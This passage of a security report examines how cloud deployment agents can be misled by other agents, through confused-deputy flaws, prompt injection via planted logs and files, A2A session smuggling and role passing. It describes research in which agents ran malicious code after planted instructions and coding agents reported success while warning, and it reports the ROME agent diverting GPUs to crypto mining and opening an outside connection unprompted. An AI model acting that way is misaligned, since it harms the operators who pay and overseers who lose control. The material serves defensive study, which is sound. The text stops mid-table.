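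O'Leary also argues that Google has fixed this pattern before. One of his examples is a flaw in Composer, Google's service for running automated workflows. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in GCP Composer*, Google confirmed the flaw in October 2024, nine days after Tenable reported it.

Varonis points out that Config Connector would be hard to fix by checking the developer's own permissions, because the product exists so that developers do not need a Google Cloud identity. The shop has a similar problem, since its management agent is designed to be unable to make changes. AWS and Microsoft limit the damage in their equivalents by dividing the authority. AWS uses a separate controller for each cloud service, so a user who misuses the storage controller cannot change permissions. Microsoft's version can use a different managed identity for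 each namespace. Both designs reduce the permissions that the deputy contributes in the formula.

The second case concerns Azure Backup for AKS, which backs up clusters in Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service. Its Backup Contributor role carries no permissions inside Kubernetes. In *Microsoft Silently Patched a CVSS 9.9 Privilege Escalation in Azure Backup*, O'Leary (2026) reported that someone with this role could enable backup on a cluster, and Azure would then automatically give the backup service full administrative access to it. The person could then extract secrets through the backups or restore hostile software into the cluster.

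Microsoft and O'Leary disagree about the facts. In *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued* (Sharma, 2026), Microsoft says that the behaviour was expected, that it required existing administrative privileges, and that the company had made no product changes in response. O'Leary says that the attack gives a person administrative access to the cluster without requiring it beforehand. He also says that his original method failed in May with errors he had not seen in March, and that customers now had to grant the backup service its access by hand. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, validated his finding on 16 April. It closed the case three weeks later under rules that leave Microsoft to decide whether flaws in its own products receive an entry in CVE, the public register of vulnerabilities.

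CERT/CC's validation makes the original report hard to dismiss. The evidence for a silent fix is weaker. Microsoft's instructions for configuring AKS backup include granting the access before continuing. This matches what O'Leary saw in May but does not show how the product behaved in March.

O'Leary classifies both cases under the confused deputy entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry, as reproduced in GCVE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, describes a product that forwards a request without sufficiently preserving its original source, so the request appears to come from the product itself. A deployment agent that calls the cloud with only its own credentials fits this description, however capable its model is.

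### ServiceNow agents that recruit one another

In both Kubernetes cases, a person submits the request to one known program. Some agent platforms also let agents find each other and pass work to each other even if no engineer planned that connection.

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT incidents and other internal requests, and its Now Assist platform adds AI agents to that software. According to The Hacker News (2025), the security company AppOmni reported in November 2025 that an attacker could exploit these agents by planting an instruction in data that a harmless agent will later read. That agent then gets a more powerful agent to carry out the instruction. The attacker could use this method to copy company data, alter records and gain higher privileges.

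The default settings made this possible. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, ServiceNow automatically grouped agents into teams and marked them as discoverable, so other agents could find them and ask for their help. The customer's choice of language model also mattered. AppOmni says the attack worked even with the platform's protection features switched on.

Aaron Costello, who leads AppOmni's research on online business software, said that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under those defaults. As with Config Connector, the product worked as designed, and the danger came from combining settings that an administrator might never have considered together.

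If the default settings make every agent in a team act on every other agent's requests, then by the reach formula each agent's reach is the combined permissions of the whole team. Adding one powerful agent then enlarges the reach of all the others. A team of ten agents has 90 possible routes for a request from one agent to another, and a customer who keeps the defaults may never have looked at any of them individually.

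AppOmni recommends supervised execution, which requires a person to approve an agent's actions, and switching off the settings that let agents override this. It also recommends putting agents with different duties into separate teams, which removes routes between them. Its advice to monitor agents' behaviour is also reasonable, though AppOmni sells a product for this.

ServiceNow's agents mostly handle business records, so the case is not direct evidence about cloud deployment. But many companies manage their cloud incidents with the same kind of software. If one agent in a team also holds cloud credentials, an instruction planted in an incident record could reach the control plane in the same way.

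### What a signature on a message proves

A natural response is to make agents prove who they are. Often, the software that runs the management agent signs each message with a secret key, and the deployment agent's software checks the signature with a matching public key. Someone without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature, and changing even one word of a message makes its signature invalid. If every message also contains a serial number or the time, the recipient can reject an old message that an attacker has copied and sent again.

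The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes flaws that the researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. When a model calls a tool, it produces a structured instruction with the tool's name and inputs, and the surrounding software executes it. In products from AWS, Google and the web development company Vercel, that software could accept a correctly formatted instruction without checking that the model had produced it. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so training it to be more cautious could not have prevented them.

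In the AWS flaw, the system verified who sent a request but not where the tool instructions inside it came from. An attacker who was an authenticated user of Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, could therefore put a tool instruction into the last message of a request. AWS has since made the service reject such instructions. Google and Vercel have also fixed their flaws, which were harder to exploit. Vercel's, for example, required hostile code to be running already inside the agent's isolated environment. In all three products, an attacker could do only what the agent's tools allowed.

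Signed messages would stop an impostor from sending the shop's deployment agent a false request, unless the impostor had stolen the signing key. They would not stop the request to widen access to all the storage, because the management agent did send it. The signing software signs whatever the model writes, so the signature is valid regardless of what led the model to write the request.

A signature also shows only that the management agent cited a log entry as evidence for its request, not that the entry exists or that its advice came from the shop's programmers. If the deployment agent checks the log itself, it may read the same planted text that misled the management agent.

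A request's origin can also be lost when the request passes through several agents. If the deployment agent forwards the management agent's request to the access agent under its own signature, the access agent receives a valid message from the deployment agent but may have no record of where the request began. To preserve the origin, each agent would have to pass on the earlier signed messages along with its own.

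A genuine identity can still be too broad to be useful. senyuuri's *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* gives the example of AppSync, an AWS service that can call other AWS services for its customers. A company that lets AppSync assume one of its roles is trusting a service that every AWS customer shares. AWS lets the company add a condition that accepts only calls made for its own account, but the condition is optional and companies often leave it out. Without it, only AppSync's internal checks keep other AWS customers from using the role. A signature from "the management agent" would be too broad in the same way if a company ran many copies of the agent, for different teams, under one key.

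Knowing the sender does let the shop treat senders differently. Its engineers could set the deployment agent's software to accept signed requests from the management agent to restart services, but reject any to change permissions. They could also revoke the management agent's key once they discovered that someone had compromised it, without shutting down the other agents.

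## Whether agents refuse harmful requests from other agents

After the deployment agent's software accepts a signature, its language model still has to decide whether the request is sensible. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, so the shop's engineers might expect the deployment agent to refuse a request to open all the storage. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether models still refuse when the request comes through another agent. The results are discouraging, although the models tested are now old.

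### A team that ran code its members would refuse

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested teams of agents in which one agent reads files, another browses the web, another writes code and another runs it. In most of the teams, an orchestrator agent assigns the work, reads each member's report and decides which agent acts next. The researchers built the teams with three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) and ran them on four 2024 models, two from OpenAI and two from Google.

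Each trial began with a harmless request from a user, such as to show the contents of a file. In the simplest version, the file held a fake error message, according to which the contents could be seen only by running the file as a program. Running it would have given an outsider remote control of the computer. The file reader passed the message to the orchestrator, which treated it as real and ordered the agent that runs code to run the file.

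None of these agents was malicious, and the file reader reported what it had found. But the attacker's text looked like another agent's status report when it reached the orchestrator. An orchestrator cannot simply ignore such reports, because it relies on them to find another way when a step fails. Triedman and colleagues describe the file reader as a confused deputy that makes the attacker's request look trustworthy. The shop's management agent could make the visitor's log entry look trustworthy in the same way.

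In the main test, a web page led the team to download the harmful file. Teams running on GPT-4o executed the code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator, with 60 trials for each combination. The range was 8% to 97% when the harmful file was already on the computer, and 25% to 37% when a single web page or a screenshot carried the attack. The 90% and the 8% both come from MetaGPT, so a single test is not a reliable basis for ranking the frameworks.

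When a user directly asked for malicious code to be run, GPT-4o refused in 72% of trials and never ran it. Gemini 1.5 Flash, by contrast, never refused the direct request, and teams of agents using it ran the code in 41% of those trials. When the attack came in a local file, AutoGen teams using Gemini 1.5 Flash ran the code in at most 20% of trials. A company that tests its deployment agent by typing harmful requests into it therefore learns little about how the agent will treat the same requests from another agent.

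Agents also ran harmful code without an orchestrator. In one AutoGen arrangement, the agents take turns in a fixed order, so no orchestrator chooses who acts next. With GPT-4o, this team ran the harmful code in 73% of the main trials, compared with 58% and 65% for the two AutoGen teams that had an orchestrator. The agents could still see part of the history of one another's work, which was apparently enough to lead them to run the code.

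Some agents recognised the danger, but their team ran the code anyway. In one run, the agent that writes code refused to write anything malicious. The file reader then wrote a harmful program itself, with a comment warning that nobody should execute it, and the agent that runs code executed it. In several other runs, a coding agent wrote warnings into the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. The researchers do not say how often this happened, but these runs show why one agent's refusal protects the system only if the other agents must also abide by it. If the shop's deployment agent refuses to widen access, that only delays the change if the management agent can take the same request to the access agent.

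### The same command from a user, a document and a peer

Triedman and colleagues varied how an attack reached a team of agents. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) asked more specifically whether a model is more willing to obey another agent. They gave 18 models access to a computer terminal and tried to make them install a program that gives an outsider control of the machine.

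In one arrangement, the harmful command was in the user's message. In another, the researchers hid it in a document that the agent consulted to answer an innocent question. In the peer arrangement, one agent read the poisoned document and asked a second agent, which had the terminal, to carry out the command. The researchers used six versions of the prompt and counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the program in response to at least one of them.

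| How the command reached the agent with the terminal | Models that ran it for at least one prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 17 of 18 | 94.4% |
| In hidden text in a document | 15 of 18 | 83.3% |
| In a request from another agent | 18 of 18 | 100% |

The paper's best-known claim is that models that refuse a command from a user will run it when a peer agent asks. Only Llama 4 did this in these results, because the other 17 models had already obeyed the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 also obeyed a peer after resisting the hidden text, but both had run the command for a user. Five of the models that obeyed the user had recognised that the command was malicious.

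The figures above come from a revised version of the paper. An earlier version, from July 2025, gave the peer result as 14 of 17 models (82.4%). The extra model cannot account for the rise, since 15 of 18 would be only 83.3%. Lupinacci and colleagues do not explain the change, but their way of counting may, because each additional prompt gives a model another chance to fail. One of the six prompts worked on all 18 models in the peer arrangement, so an earlier test without that prompt could easily have produced a lower figure.

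That prompt also gives better evidence of a peer effect than the headline percentages do, because its wording was the same in all three arrangements. It succeeded in 46 of 54 tests overall (85.2%), including all 18 in the peer arrangement and 28 of 36 (78%) in the other two. The models therefore obeyed more often when the request came through another agent. The difference is modest, and each model had only one attempt at each prompt in each arrangement, so chance may explain some of it.

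The agents' instructions also differed. The researchers told the agent in the peer arrangement that other agents would call on it "to complete specific operations", so it may have complied because that was its stated job. The agent that read the document may also have passed on the command without the suspicious wording around it. Both possibilities weaken the conclusion that models trust other AI systems more than they trust people. They matter less to the shop because its deployment agent has similar instructions and also receives requests that the management agent has reworded.

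### Telling an agent how much to trust another

If a deployment agent's instructions affect how readily it complies, the shop's engineers might tell it to trust the management agent less. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied how such instructions affect what information an agent discloses. They ran 1,488 conversations ("interaction chains") between an agent that holds secrets and an agent trying to get something from it. The 19 scenarios are set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition or in a Mars colony.

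In one scenario, a company's gold warehouse is on fire, and an employee asks the manager for the door code to help move the gold. The researchers tested three levels of trust, labelled 0.1 (low), 0.5 (default) and 0.9 (high). At low trust, the manager's instructions state that it does not trust this employee at all, and at high trust, that it trusts him very much. Under the main framework, both the GPT and DeepSeek models kept the code secret at low trust and disclosed it in every conversation at default and high trust.

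The main measure is the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which the agent revealed more than the task required:

E(t) = conversations at trust level t with excess disclosure ÷ all conversations at trust level t

A second measure, authorization drift, is the variance of that rate across the trust levels. With m as the average of the three rates, and the levels weighted equally, it is:

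D = [(E(0.1) − m)² + (E(0.5) − m)² + (E(0.9) − m)²] ÷ 3

A drift of zero would mean that the trust level made no difference. For the GPT model, the three rates were 0.05, 0.34 and 0.41, so m is 0.27 and D is 0.024. The table shows the results under the main framework, including results for two defences tried on DeepSeek and Llama.

| Model and defence | Low trust | Default trust | High trust | Drift |
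|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, no defence | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.024 |
| Qwen, no defence | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek, no defence | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek, secrets split up | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek, guardian agent | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3 8B, secrets split up | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.009 |
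| Llama 3 8B, guardian agent | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.013 |

All four models disclosed more as trust rose, but some of that increase follows from the design. Xu and colleagues define higher trust to include looser checks on disclosure and permission to give more detailed answers, so the results do not isolate the effect of telling a model to trust someone.

The researchers also report that trust made the agents more successful at their tasks, which is why they call the result a paradox. Their evidence that trust improved success is poor. The success rates they quote for Llama are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite for them shows over-exposure. In some scenarios, such as the warehouse fire, disclosing the secret is also arguably the sensible way to complete the task.

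One defence splits each secret among several agents, so no single agent can give it away. The other adds a guardian agent that checks each message before it is sent. At high trust, both reduced over-exposure by 20% to 49%, but the agents still disclosed too much in more than a third of conversations. Both defences also need extra turns and take longer. At low trust, splitting the secrets raised over-exposure from 0.12 to 0.21 for DeepSeek and from 0.05 to 0.15 for Llama. The researchers attribute this to the additional messages, which their strict measure counts as slight exposure even when they contain no personal data. The guardian also made Llama slightly worse at low and default trust.

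Requests that were urgent or outside the agent's normal duties produced an over-exposure rate of 0.41, while openly malicious ones such as impersonation produced 0.20. A management agent sends many of its requests during an incident, when urgency is normal. The agents in the experiment had no tools, so they could reveal a secret but could not change anything. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a deployment agent, but they suggest that engineers should be cautious about describing the management agent as a trusted colleague in the deployment agent's instructions.

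### Requests spread over a conversation

Agents that communicate over the A2A protocol can hold a conversation and remember earlier messages. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how a malicious agent can exploit this in an attack the team calls agent session smuggling. Another agent asks the malicious agent for help. Before giving the expected answer, the malicious agent sends further questions or instructions, which the asking agent treats as part of the task. The user who started the task normally sees only the final answer.

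Unit 42 built two demonstrations with a financial assistant that asks a research assistant for market news. In one, the research assistant asked seemingly harmless clarifying questions and gradually obtained the financial assistant's instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In the other, it added requirements to the task, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. The second demonstration assumed that the attacker already knew the financial assistant's tools, which an attacker could discover using the method in the first.

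The attack works because an agent that asks for help has to accept some questions in return, and because a model interprets each new message in light of earlier ones. It doesn't depend on a flaw in A2A. A malicious agent can also see why a request failed and try a different explanation, whereas a planted log entry is fixed text.

In the shop, the deployment agent might reasonably ask the management agent which storage areas the order service uses. A compromised management agent could answer with a false list. It could also request the narrow permission first and, once the deployment agent granted it, report that the fault persists and ask for a little more access. Each step would look like ordinary fault-finding, and the deployment agent might never see a request as broad as the one it would have refused.

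Unit 42 suggests comparing each message with the conversation's original purpose and ending the session if a message strays from it. That might have caught the share purchase, which had nothing to do with a request for news. It would be less useful in the shop, because widening the order service's access is closely related to a fault in which that service lost access.

The evidence is limited to these two demonstrations. Unit 42 gives no success rates, had not seen the attack in real use, and belongs to a company that sells protection against such attacks. It considers the risk lower where a single administrator controls all the agents, as in the shop. That is reasonable for outsiders' agents, but it applies to the shop's own management agent only if the shop still controls it. The risk is higher where a company connects agents from different suppliers, as in the link between New Relic and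 AWS DevOps Agent.

### Whether the results apply to a current deployment agent

These experiments may exaggerate the danger because their models are out of date. Triedman and colleagues used models from 2024, and the newest models in the other two papers date from 2025. No one appears to have published a repeat of any of the three experiments with the leading models of 2026. Resistance has improved in a related test, LogJack, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command. The percentages reported here are therefore not reliable estimates for a deployment agent installed today.

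Newer models may be harder to deceive but do more damage once an attacker has deceived them. In the Crew AI trials, Triedman and colleagues also tried to steal data with instructions in a local file. The theft succeeded in 65% of trials when GPT-4o was the orchestrator and the smaller GPT-4o mini did the work, but in only 23% when the two models swapped places. They suggest that a more capable orchestrator carries out a long attack more reliably, as it would any other long task.

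The test systems were also permissive. In both code-execution studies, the agents could run any program, while a real deployment agent may be able to call only a fixed set of cloud operations. Lupinacci and colleagues deliberately kept their safety instructions short, asking the agents only to work "efficiently and securely". A company could write stricter instructions, and an agent without a terminal cannot use one to run an attacker's program. This part of the objection applies to malicious software but not to the shop's request, which uses an operation the deployment agent needs for legitimate repairs.

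The shop's request may be harder to refuse than the ones in the experiments. A program that gives a stranger control of a computer is harmful in almost any setting, and several models recognised this. Changing a role's permissions, however, is routine. The shop's request would grant more access than the repair needs, but the deployment agent can discover this only by finding out which storage the order service actually uses. A model can get much better at spotting malicious code without getting better at recognising excessive permissions, although a capable agent with permission to inspect the account could check which storage the service uses.

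Little other research helps answer this question. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) classified 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found that attack benchmarks heavily covered user requests and tool responses but largely neglected communication between agents. No published test appears to cover a management agent instructing a deployment agent in a real cloud account. LogJack tested one agent at a time and did not let any commands take effect. In the incident that AISI disclosed in August 2026, some agents acted on one another's work, but nobody measured how often they would have refused.

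A useful test would give a deployment agent pairs of requests, one asking only for what a repair needs and one asking for more. Each pair would come from a user, from a management agent and through a ticket. The test would need to count wrongly refused repairs as well as harmful changes, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. If a deployment agent kept blocking good repairs, engineers would probably loosen its instructions until it allowed them.

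The test would also have to allow repeated attempts. If a deployment agent accepts a harmful request with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that refuses 95% of harmful requests has about an even chance of accepting at least one of 14 if the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may reject the same wording every time, or may accept more readily as an attacker learns what works. The shop's engineers can reduce the number of attempts without relying on the model by having the deployment agent's software suspend further requests for a change once the model has refused it.

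## What a misdirected deployment agent can create or weaken

Once the deployment agent accepts a harmful request, the damage depends on what its role lets it change. It may create unauthorised resources or weaken the settings that protect existing ones. New resources are usually easier to notice than weakened settings because they appear on the bill, but they often appear there too late.

An unauthorised resource can cost the company money, do work for someone else, or hold permissions that the requester lacks. A single machine can do all three. A company that caps its spending well may still be exposed to the other two harms.

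### What unauthorised machines cost

The most expensive machines that a deployment agent can start usually contain GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. One AWS machine, the p5.48xlarge, has eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*, a page from a third-party price calculator, listed it at $55.04 an hour without a reservation in April 2026. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists $41.528 an hour in most US regions for customers who reserve and pay in advance. The higher price is more relevant here because an agent would normally start a machine immediately.

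AWS sets quotas, counted in virtual processors, on how much a customer can run at once. Each family of machines has its own quota in each region (an area where AWS has data centres). AWS rejects any request that would exceed the quota, regardless of what persuaded the deployment agent to send it. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists a default quota of zero for the P family, which includes the p5.48xlarge, so a customer there who has never requested a higher quota cannot start one of these machines.

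Suppose, however, that the shop once trained a model to recommend products and had AWS raise its quota to 1,920 virtual processors. A p5.48xlarge has 192 of them. With Q as the quota, v as the virtual processors per machine and p as the hourly price, the most that the shop can spend on these machines in an hour is:

h = ⌊Q ÷ v⌋ × p = ⌊1,920 ÷ 192⌋ × $55.04 = $550.40

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of machines, which here is ten. The table shows how the total grows under three quotas.

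| Quota (virtual processors) | Machines | Cost per hour | After 12 hours | After a 72-hour weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 192 | 1 | $55.04 | $660.48 | $3,962.88 |
| 1,920 | 10 | $550.40 | $6,604.80 | $39,628.80 |

A quota therefore limits how fast the shop loses money, but the total loss still depends on how long the machines run. The shop could also lose more than one row of the table shows, because it may have raised quotas in several regions or for several families. Spot machines have separate quotas, according to AWS's *Spot Instance quotas*.

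Many companies rely on budget alerts to find out about unexpected costs. AWS Budgets sends a message when spending passes a threshold, but AWS updates its information at most three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update. Suppose the shop has spent $8,000 this month and set its alert at $20,000. With B as the threshold, S as the amount already spent and d as the delay in hours, the unauthorised machines will have cost this much by the time the alert arrives, ignoring the shop's other spending:

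L = (B − S) + h × d = ($20,000 − $8,000) + $550.40 × 12 = $18,604.80

The machines take almost 22 hours to reach the threshold and then run for another 12 before the alert. In its advice on using budgets, AWS says only that it updates billing data at least once a day. A 24-hour delay would raise the loss to $25,209.60, and the machines keep running until someone reads the alert and stops them.

An alert on actual spending also goes out only once per budget period. If a busy sales week has already triggered this month's alert, the shop will not get another when the GPU machines start. Alerts based on forecasts need about five weeks of past usage, so a new account cannot use them yet.

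The shop can also set AWS Budgets to act automatically, for example by stopping machines or attaching a rule that blocks new ones. These actions depend on the same delayed data. Stopping machines may also fail if they belong to an auto scaling group, a set of machines that AWS keeps at a chosen size. AWS restarts or replaces the stopped machines unless the shop sets up a second action that removes the permissions used to launch them.

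AWS charges for reservations at the time of booking, so faster spending data would not prevent the charge. Four p5.48xlarge machines for 48 hours would cost $7,973.38 at the current US rate, and the shop would owe that before the first machine started. A deployment agent that never needs to make reservations should not have permission to make them. It should not be able to request higher quotas either, because the limit would then depend partly on the agent's own judgement.

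### Computing power for someone else's purpose

An obvious use for stolen computing power is cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital currency in return for calculations. The thief keeps the currency, while the cloud customer pays for the machines.

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025. An attacker used stolen credentials with near-administrator permissions to enter several customers' accounts. The attacker checked each account's quotas, tested the credentials with trial requests that create nothing, and had miners running within ten minutes of getting in, too soon for a budget alert to prevent it.

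The attacker set up auto scaling groups that could grow from 20 machines to 999. Some groups used spot machines and others used ordinary ones, to fill both sets of quotas. Once the groups had used up their quotas, the attacker started individual machines to take any remaining capacity. The customers' quotas effectively limited how much the attacker could run, so an account with large unused quotas could lose more.

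The attacker also made the machines harder to remove by turning on a setting that blocks their deletion. Engineers normally use this setting to prevent accidental deletion of important servers, but here it meant that a person or a clean-up program had to turn it off on every machine before deleting it. The attacker then created a function, a small program that the provider runs on request, and let anyone on the internet call it without logging in. Finally, the attacker created a new user with full access to Amazon's email service, apparently to send phishing messages, which could harm people who had no connection with the hacked company.

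AWS stresses that the attacker exploited no flaw in its services and needed only valid credentials. It says its threat-detection service, GuardDuty, found the campaign, but does not say how much the customers lost. It suggests that companies that rarely use trial requests watch for them as an early sign of an attack. They would be a weaker sign in an account where a deployment agent uses them every day to test its changes.

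The other case had no known outside attacker. *Let It Flow* (2025) presents ROME, a language model trained to carry out long tasks with tools. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the research team as affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team trained ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds.

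Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems. The researchers first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times in different training runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. They also found from the model's logs that the agent had started those actions itself.

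The researchers report that the agent diverted GPUs from training to mining. In one instance it also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone outside control the machine despite the firewall's limits on incoming traffic. Neither the mining nor the connection was requested in the agent's tasks or needed to complete them. The researchers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning combined with free use of tools. This explanation is plausible, but they support it only with a description of the logs. They do not report how many episodes involved mining or who would have received the currency.

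Neither case involved one agent instructing another. The AWS attacker used scripts and stolen credentials, and ROME acted alone during training. The AWS case is a fair guide to what a deployment agent with similar permissions could do at an attacker's request, because the control plane would accept the same calls from either. ROME is weaker evidence about deployment agents, but it shows a harm that quotas don't catch. The GPUs were already running for a legitimate purpose, so the agent did not have to create anything. A deployment agent could cause the same harm by changing the program on an existing machine, and the shop might notice only a slower service.

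### A new machine with its own permissions

A cheap machine can be more dangerous than an expensive one if it has a powerful role. Programs on a cloud machine often need permissions, for example to read from storage, so whoever creates the machine can attach a role to it. The programs can then get temporary credentials for that role whenever they need them. AWS calls attaching a role in this way "passing" it. Functions and many other services work similarly.

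The person or agent that creates the machine needs permission to pass the role, and the role must be set up to accept the service that will use it. But the creator does not need the role's own permissions. AWS gives the example of Alice, who has no permission to use its storage service. If she can pass another service a role that has storage access, that service can read or change the storage for her.

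In the shop, suppose the engineers have removed the deployment agent's permission to read customer records and to change other roles. It can still create servers and pass roles to them. The management agent asks for a small server to check whether last night's backup is readable, names the role the backup system uses, and supplies the program to run. Once the deployment agent creates the server, the program can read everything the backup role can, including the customer records, although neither agent's own role allows access to those records.

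The formula for an agent's reach needs another term to cover this case. If a deployment agent b can create machines, choose what they run, and pass any of the roles r₁ to rₖ, its effective permissions are:

P*(b) = P(b) ∪ P(r₁) ∪ P(r₂) ∪ … ∪ P(rₖ)

The shop then uses P*(b) instead of P(b) to work out the management agent's reach. An auditor could easily miss this, because the right to pass roles is only one line among the deployment agent's own permissions.

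Most services are given the role only once, when someone sets up the resource. The new server can therefore keep using the backup role even if the shop later discovers the bad request and revokes the deployment agent's credentials. The engineers have to find the server and either remove it or take the role away from it. Quotas and budget alerts are little help because a small server uses few virtual processors and costs very little.

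Role passing is also easy to miss in the activity record. Passing a role is a permission, not a separate request to the control plane, so it has no entry of its own. An engineer has to open the entry for creating the server or function and check which role it received.

An administrator can limit which roles an agent may pass and to which services. In most cases, AWS advises against allowing every role, because that can give someone more privileges than intended, and it bars its own DevOps Agent from passing roles. A common compromise is to allow all roles whose names start with a given prefix. This is convenient, but the agent can then also pass any role that an engineer later creates with that prefix.

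### Settings that a change can weaken

Changing one line is often enough to weaken a security setting, and the same line may be correct elsewhere in the account. The change may not raise the bill or start a new machine. The table groups the main settings by what they do.

| Setting | What it protects | A weakening in a proposed change | A legitimate task that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network exposure | Machines and databases from connections by strangers | A firewall rule that accepts connections from any address | Opening a website to customers |
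| Public storage | Files from readers the company has not chosen | A storage policy that lets anyone read | Publishing product photographs |
| Identity permissions | Resources from programs and people that do not need them | Access to every storage area instead of one | Restoring access after an error |
| Encryption | Data on a stolen disk or an intercepted connection | A missing encryption setting, or an unencrypted connection | Finding out why two services cannot connect |
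| Logging | The evidence of who did what | A record switched off or kept for less time | Reducing storage costs |

Whether network exposure is a weakness depends heavily on what the resource is for. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) defines an unrestricted address as a security weakness when it could let any network connect to a database or cloud service. The shop's website has to accept connections from everywhere, but its database should accept them only from the shop's own programs. A deployment agent that sees the firewall rule without knowing what runs behind it cannot tell a necessary opening from a dangerous one. An attacker can also expose a resource without changing a firewall. In the mining campaign, the attacker did this by removing the function's login requirement.

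Public storage has a similar problem because people add new kinds of files to existing storage areas. An area called "images" may have held only photographs when an engineer named it, but a year later it may also hold scanned invoices. Before approving public access, an agent should check what the area contains now and which programs write to it.

Each identity role has a list of what it may do and a separate list of who may assume it, and a reviewer can easily check only one. Adding an outside account to the second list lets that account use all of the role's permissions without changing the first list. Companies also commonly make this change for legitimate reasons, such as giving a monitoring supplier access to their account.

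A deployment agent may weaken encryption by omitting a line from the description, which is harder to notice than an incorrect one. Some changes destroy a machine and build another, as in the Azure task that Yang and colleagues set, and the new machine's disk may be unencrypted if the description does not specify encryption. Encryption also does little against a program that has permission to read the data, since the storage service usually decrypts it for that program. The shop should therefore not rely on encryption to make up for broad permissions.

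Weaker logging makes other harmful changes harder to find, though it exposes no data by itself. The order of changes therefore matters. If the deployment agent agrees to stop recording access to customer files on Monday, the shop may have no evidence of who read them on Tuesday. Storing logs costs money, so a management agent whose job includes saving money would have good reason to suggest keeping fewer.

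Weak settings are also common without any attack. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study that found at least one security weakness in 10.4% to 40.1% of infrastructure scripts, depending on the group of projects, so one more weak setting may not stand out. An agent that copies the style of existing files may also copy their weaknesses.

### Two acceptable changes that expose data together

The shop keeps its product photographs in a private storage area. On Monday, the management agent reports that the website loads the photographs slowly and asks the deployment agent to make the area public so that browsers can fetch them directly. The deployment agent checks the contents, finds only photographs and agrees.

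On Thursday, a program that prepares delivery lists for the courier loses access to its usual storage area. The management agent suggests saving the lists in the photograph area, where the program already has permission to write. This changes no security setting, so the deployment agent agrees again, and customers' names and addresses are now on the public internet.

Each change would have been safe without the other. The data leaks only if both of these conditions hold:

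exposed = (the area is public) AND (the area holds personal data)

Monday's change met the first condition, and Thursday's met the second. Reversing the order would give the same result. A reviewer can catch the problem only by comparing the second request with the state of the account after the first. A deployment agent that starts a new conversation for every request will not remember Monday's request, so it has to look up the area's settings before it agrees to a new use.

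The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of changes. Among n changes there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 20 changes in a week give 190 pairs, and also 1,140 groups of three. Most of these combinations contain unrelated changes, and software can discard pairs that affect unrelated resources, but a person who reviews changes one at a time will not examine many of the remaining combinations.

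An attacker who controls the management agent could deliberately split a harmful change, sending the first half as a message and filing the second as a ticket a week later. But two engineers in different teams could easily have made the same two requests without intending any harm.

### Repairs that leave the fault in place

An honest agent can also leave a setting weak while trying to strengthen it. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) tested whether three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick) could repair security faults in infrastructure files. The test used 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files, all from the test suite of Checkov, a program that scans such files for known faults.

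A repair counted as successful only if it passed three checks. The file had to be readable, Checkov had to stop reporting the original fault, and it could not report any new type of fault. The success rate, which Chauhan calls the verified-fix rate, is:

VFR = repairs that pass all three checks ÷ all files in the test

Chauhan tested three ways of prompting the model to fix a security fault. The plain prompt contained the file and a general instruction to fix the fault. The structured prompt added the name of the rule, the affected resource and the relevant lines, and required an answer in a fixed format. The third method began with the structured prompt and, if a check failed, returned the results to the model for up to two more attempts. The table gives the success rates for the Terraform files.

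| Model | Plain request | Structured request | Up to three checked attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
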